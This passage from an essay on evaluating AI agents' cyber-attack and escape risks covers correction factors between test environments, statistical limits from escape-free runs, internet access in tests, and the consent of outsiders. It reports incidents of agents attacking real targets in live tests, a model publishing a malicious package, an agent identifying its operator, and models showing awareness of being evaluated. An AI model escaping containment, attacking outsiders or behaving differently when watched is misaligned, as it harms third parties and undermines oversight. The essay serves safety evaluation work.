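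OpenAI measured this kind of gap by accident. In a test supervised by human experts, Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a web browser. Investigators later found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. According to Gooding, Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. The lack of those protections had made the task easier, but it didn't account for the model's success.

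#### When the correction fails

Calibration fails mainly when the gap between results with mock services and results on a sealed range changes with the model's ability. Suppose an older agent steals the key in 30 per cent of runs with mock services but only 6 per cent on the range, because it usually can't handle the real database software. A newer agent succeeds in 40 per cent of runs with mock services, so the researchers apply the older agent's correction factor of 0.2 and predict 8 per cent on the range. But the newer agent can handle the real software almost as easily as the imitation, and its true rate there is 36 per cent.

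Published results for Sol and Astra also show how badly an old correction can underestimate a new model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on short network attacks of 94 per cent for Sol and 100 per cent for Astra. On Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. Someone who used Sol's results to convert Astra's short-task score into a FrontierCyber score would have predicted about 16 per cent, but Astra solved 38 per cent. This isn't a true calibration, because the two measurements use different tasks.

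Zero Energy is a more extreme case because Sol never succeeded there. Any correction factor based on those results would be zero and would predict no successes for every later model. Researchers need to repeat the calibration with each new model, even if they can do only a few runs at the more realistic level.

The gap can also depend on whether an agent believes the setup is real. If it recognises invented replies as fake but takes the mock services for real ones, part of the gap comes from a difference in its willingness to attack. A factor measured on that agent's model then won't apply to a model that recognises both as fake, or neither.

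Errors compound when researchers correct across several levels in turn. If three correction factors are each 25 per cent too low, the final estimate is 42 per cent of the right value, and if each is 25 per cent too high, it is almost double.

The gap between a sealed range and the live world is the hardest to measure, because doing so directly would mean staging attacks on outsiders. The incidents of 2026 are a poor substitute for direct measurement. Mythos 5's live runs at AISI and Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations used different exercises and counted different actions, so dividing one rate by the other wouldn't give a usable correction factor.

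### How little clean runs prove

A laboratory that wants to move to a riskier level may point out that nothing has escaped so far. Suppose the freight company's agent has completed 100 runs without once reaching an outside system. If its chance of escaping in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

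*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295, or about 3 per cent.

After 100 runs without an escape, the true escape rate could still be about 3 per cent. Any higher rate would have produced 100 clean runs less than 5 per cent of the time. At a rate of 3 per cent, another 1,000 runs would include about 30 escapes. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so researchers would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring it down to 1 in 1,000.

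A set of 100 runs can easily miss rare failures. In its own tests, Anthropic initially found about one affected run in 23,500. At that rate, a set of 100 would contain no affected runs more than 99 per cent of the time.

The calculation is also too optimistic if the runs aren't independent. Four of the six runs behind Anthropic's figure repeated the same exercise. Suppose the freight company's 100 runs consist of ten repeats of each of ten exercises, and whether the agent escapes depends entirely on the exercise. The researchers then have only ten independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 26 per cent. Even with 100 independent runs, the limit doubles to about 6 per cent if the researchers notice only half of the escapes.

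Adding runs doesn't correct for differences between a test and real use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified no data in 20,000 simulated runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would do. The same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.015 per cent on the rate of falsification in such runs. But Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much it reasoned, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo therefore said that the low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence either way about the model's alignment. In September, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

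Even the 3 per cent limit no longer applies once a more capable model is used. The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of escape, and nobody has measured the new model's chance. The new model may find a route that the old one couldn't use, or keep trying for longer after its first attempts fail. If Sol had failed on Zero Energy 12 times, the upper limit on its success rate would have been 22 per cent, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. New tools or a larger computing budget can also invalidate a limit, even if the model stays the same.

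A success is stronger evidence about what a model can do than a failure is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task proves that a system can do it, which sets a lower bound on its abilities. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the system might succeed with more time, better tools or different instructions.

### Should a test include internet access?

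The main argument for internet access is that attackers have it, so an offline test may underestimate a model. According to OpenAI, AISI allowed live access in July partly for realism.

Zero Energy weakens the argument, because the models solved AISI's hardest range with the internet off. So offline tests can reveal dangerous abilities, although AISI thinks the models could probably do more than it observed. Offline tests are least reliable when an agent fails, because the lack of internet access might be the reason.

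Others want testers to justify internet access each time. A commentator in SecurityBrief UK advises security teams to block agents' access by default and grant it only when a task needs it. Willison, who writes about AI and software, was surprised that AISI had run its July agents without any network sandboxing. Given that the cyber filters were also off, he was not at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks, but hasn't proposed a rule.

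I think researchers should, by default, justify internet access separately for each test, because they usually need it only to get particular files. If the freight company's agent needs a scanning tool or manuals, researchers can copy them into the range. The case for access is stronger when the test is about live information itself, such as whether an agent can use a security notice published that morning. Even then, researchers may be able to fetch the notice and pass it in.

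Some live tests shouldn't be run at all. To learn how often real programmers accept malicious code from an agent, researchers would have to send malicious code to programmers who hadn't agreed to receive it. Better monitoring would reduce the damage, but the researchers would still be deceiving those programmers.

### People who never agreed to take part

Text-only scenarios and tests with simulated tools or mock services don't need to involve anyone outside the experiment. The remaining concern is mostly that researchers may put real names or personal data into the scenario.

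A sealed range can contain software whose makers never agreed to the test. Attacking a private copy doesn't touch the makers' systems, but any flaw the agent finds affects them and their customers, so researchers should report it to the makers privately.

A copy of a real system raises a larger problem, because it may include records about customers and employees. The freight company's agreement to have its software copied doesn't mean its customers have agreed to let an attacking agent read their addresses. Researchers can replace the records with invented ones, but other traces may still identify people. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation it was in and inferred the identity of a human operator.

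Consent limits live tests most severely. A firm can authorise an attack on its own machines, but not on its package supplier or cloud provider. The security company Sophos warns that an agent testing a firm's own systems may target the firm's suppliers without anyone's permission. Having a person approve each action that reaches outside the firm doesn't solve this, because that person can't consent on the outside party's behalf.

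Researchers can ask known participants for consent in advance. Participants who know when an attack will come will be unusually watchful, but volunteers could agree to receive unannounced attacks over several months. This wouldn't protect people whom nobody had thought to ask. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached a security company that the model had no information about, and Anthropic couldn't have sought that company's consent beforehand.

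### Choosing the lowest adequate level

The freight company wants to know whether its monitor detects the agent sending the key outside. Simulated tools would be enough to test a monitor that reads commands, but testing one that watches network traffic requires mock services. Neither test requires the company's live database.

Researchers can choose a level for other questions as follows:

1. Write down the decision that depends on the result and the conditions in which the result should hold. Le recommends matching a study's design to the decision and reporting when its result would not apply.
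2. Start with a text-only scenario and identify what it leaves untested. Move up a level only if the untested part could change the decision.
3. At the chosen level, replace every part of the attack that doesn't have to be real.
4. Run a small sample at the next level up, if that is safe, and measure the gap. If the gap could reverse the decision, use the more realistic level for the main experiment.
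5. List the outsiders whom the agent could affect, both in normal operation and if containment fails. If the experiment depends on people who haven't agreed to take part, don't run it, and report the question as unanswered.
6. Repeat these steps when the model, its tools or its computing budget changes.
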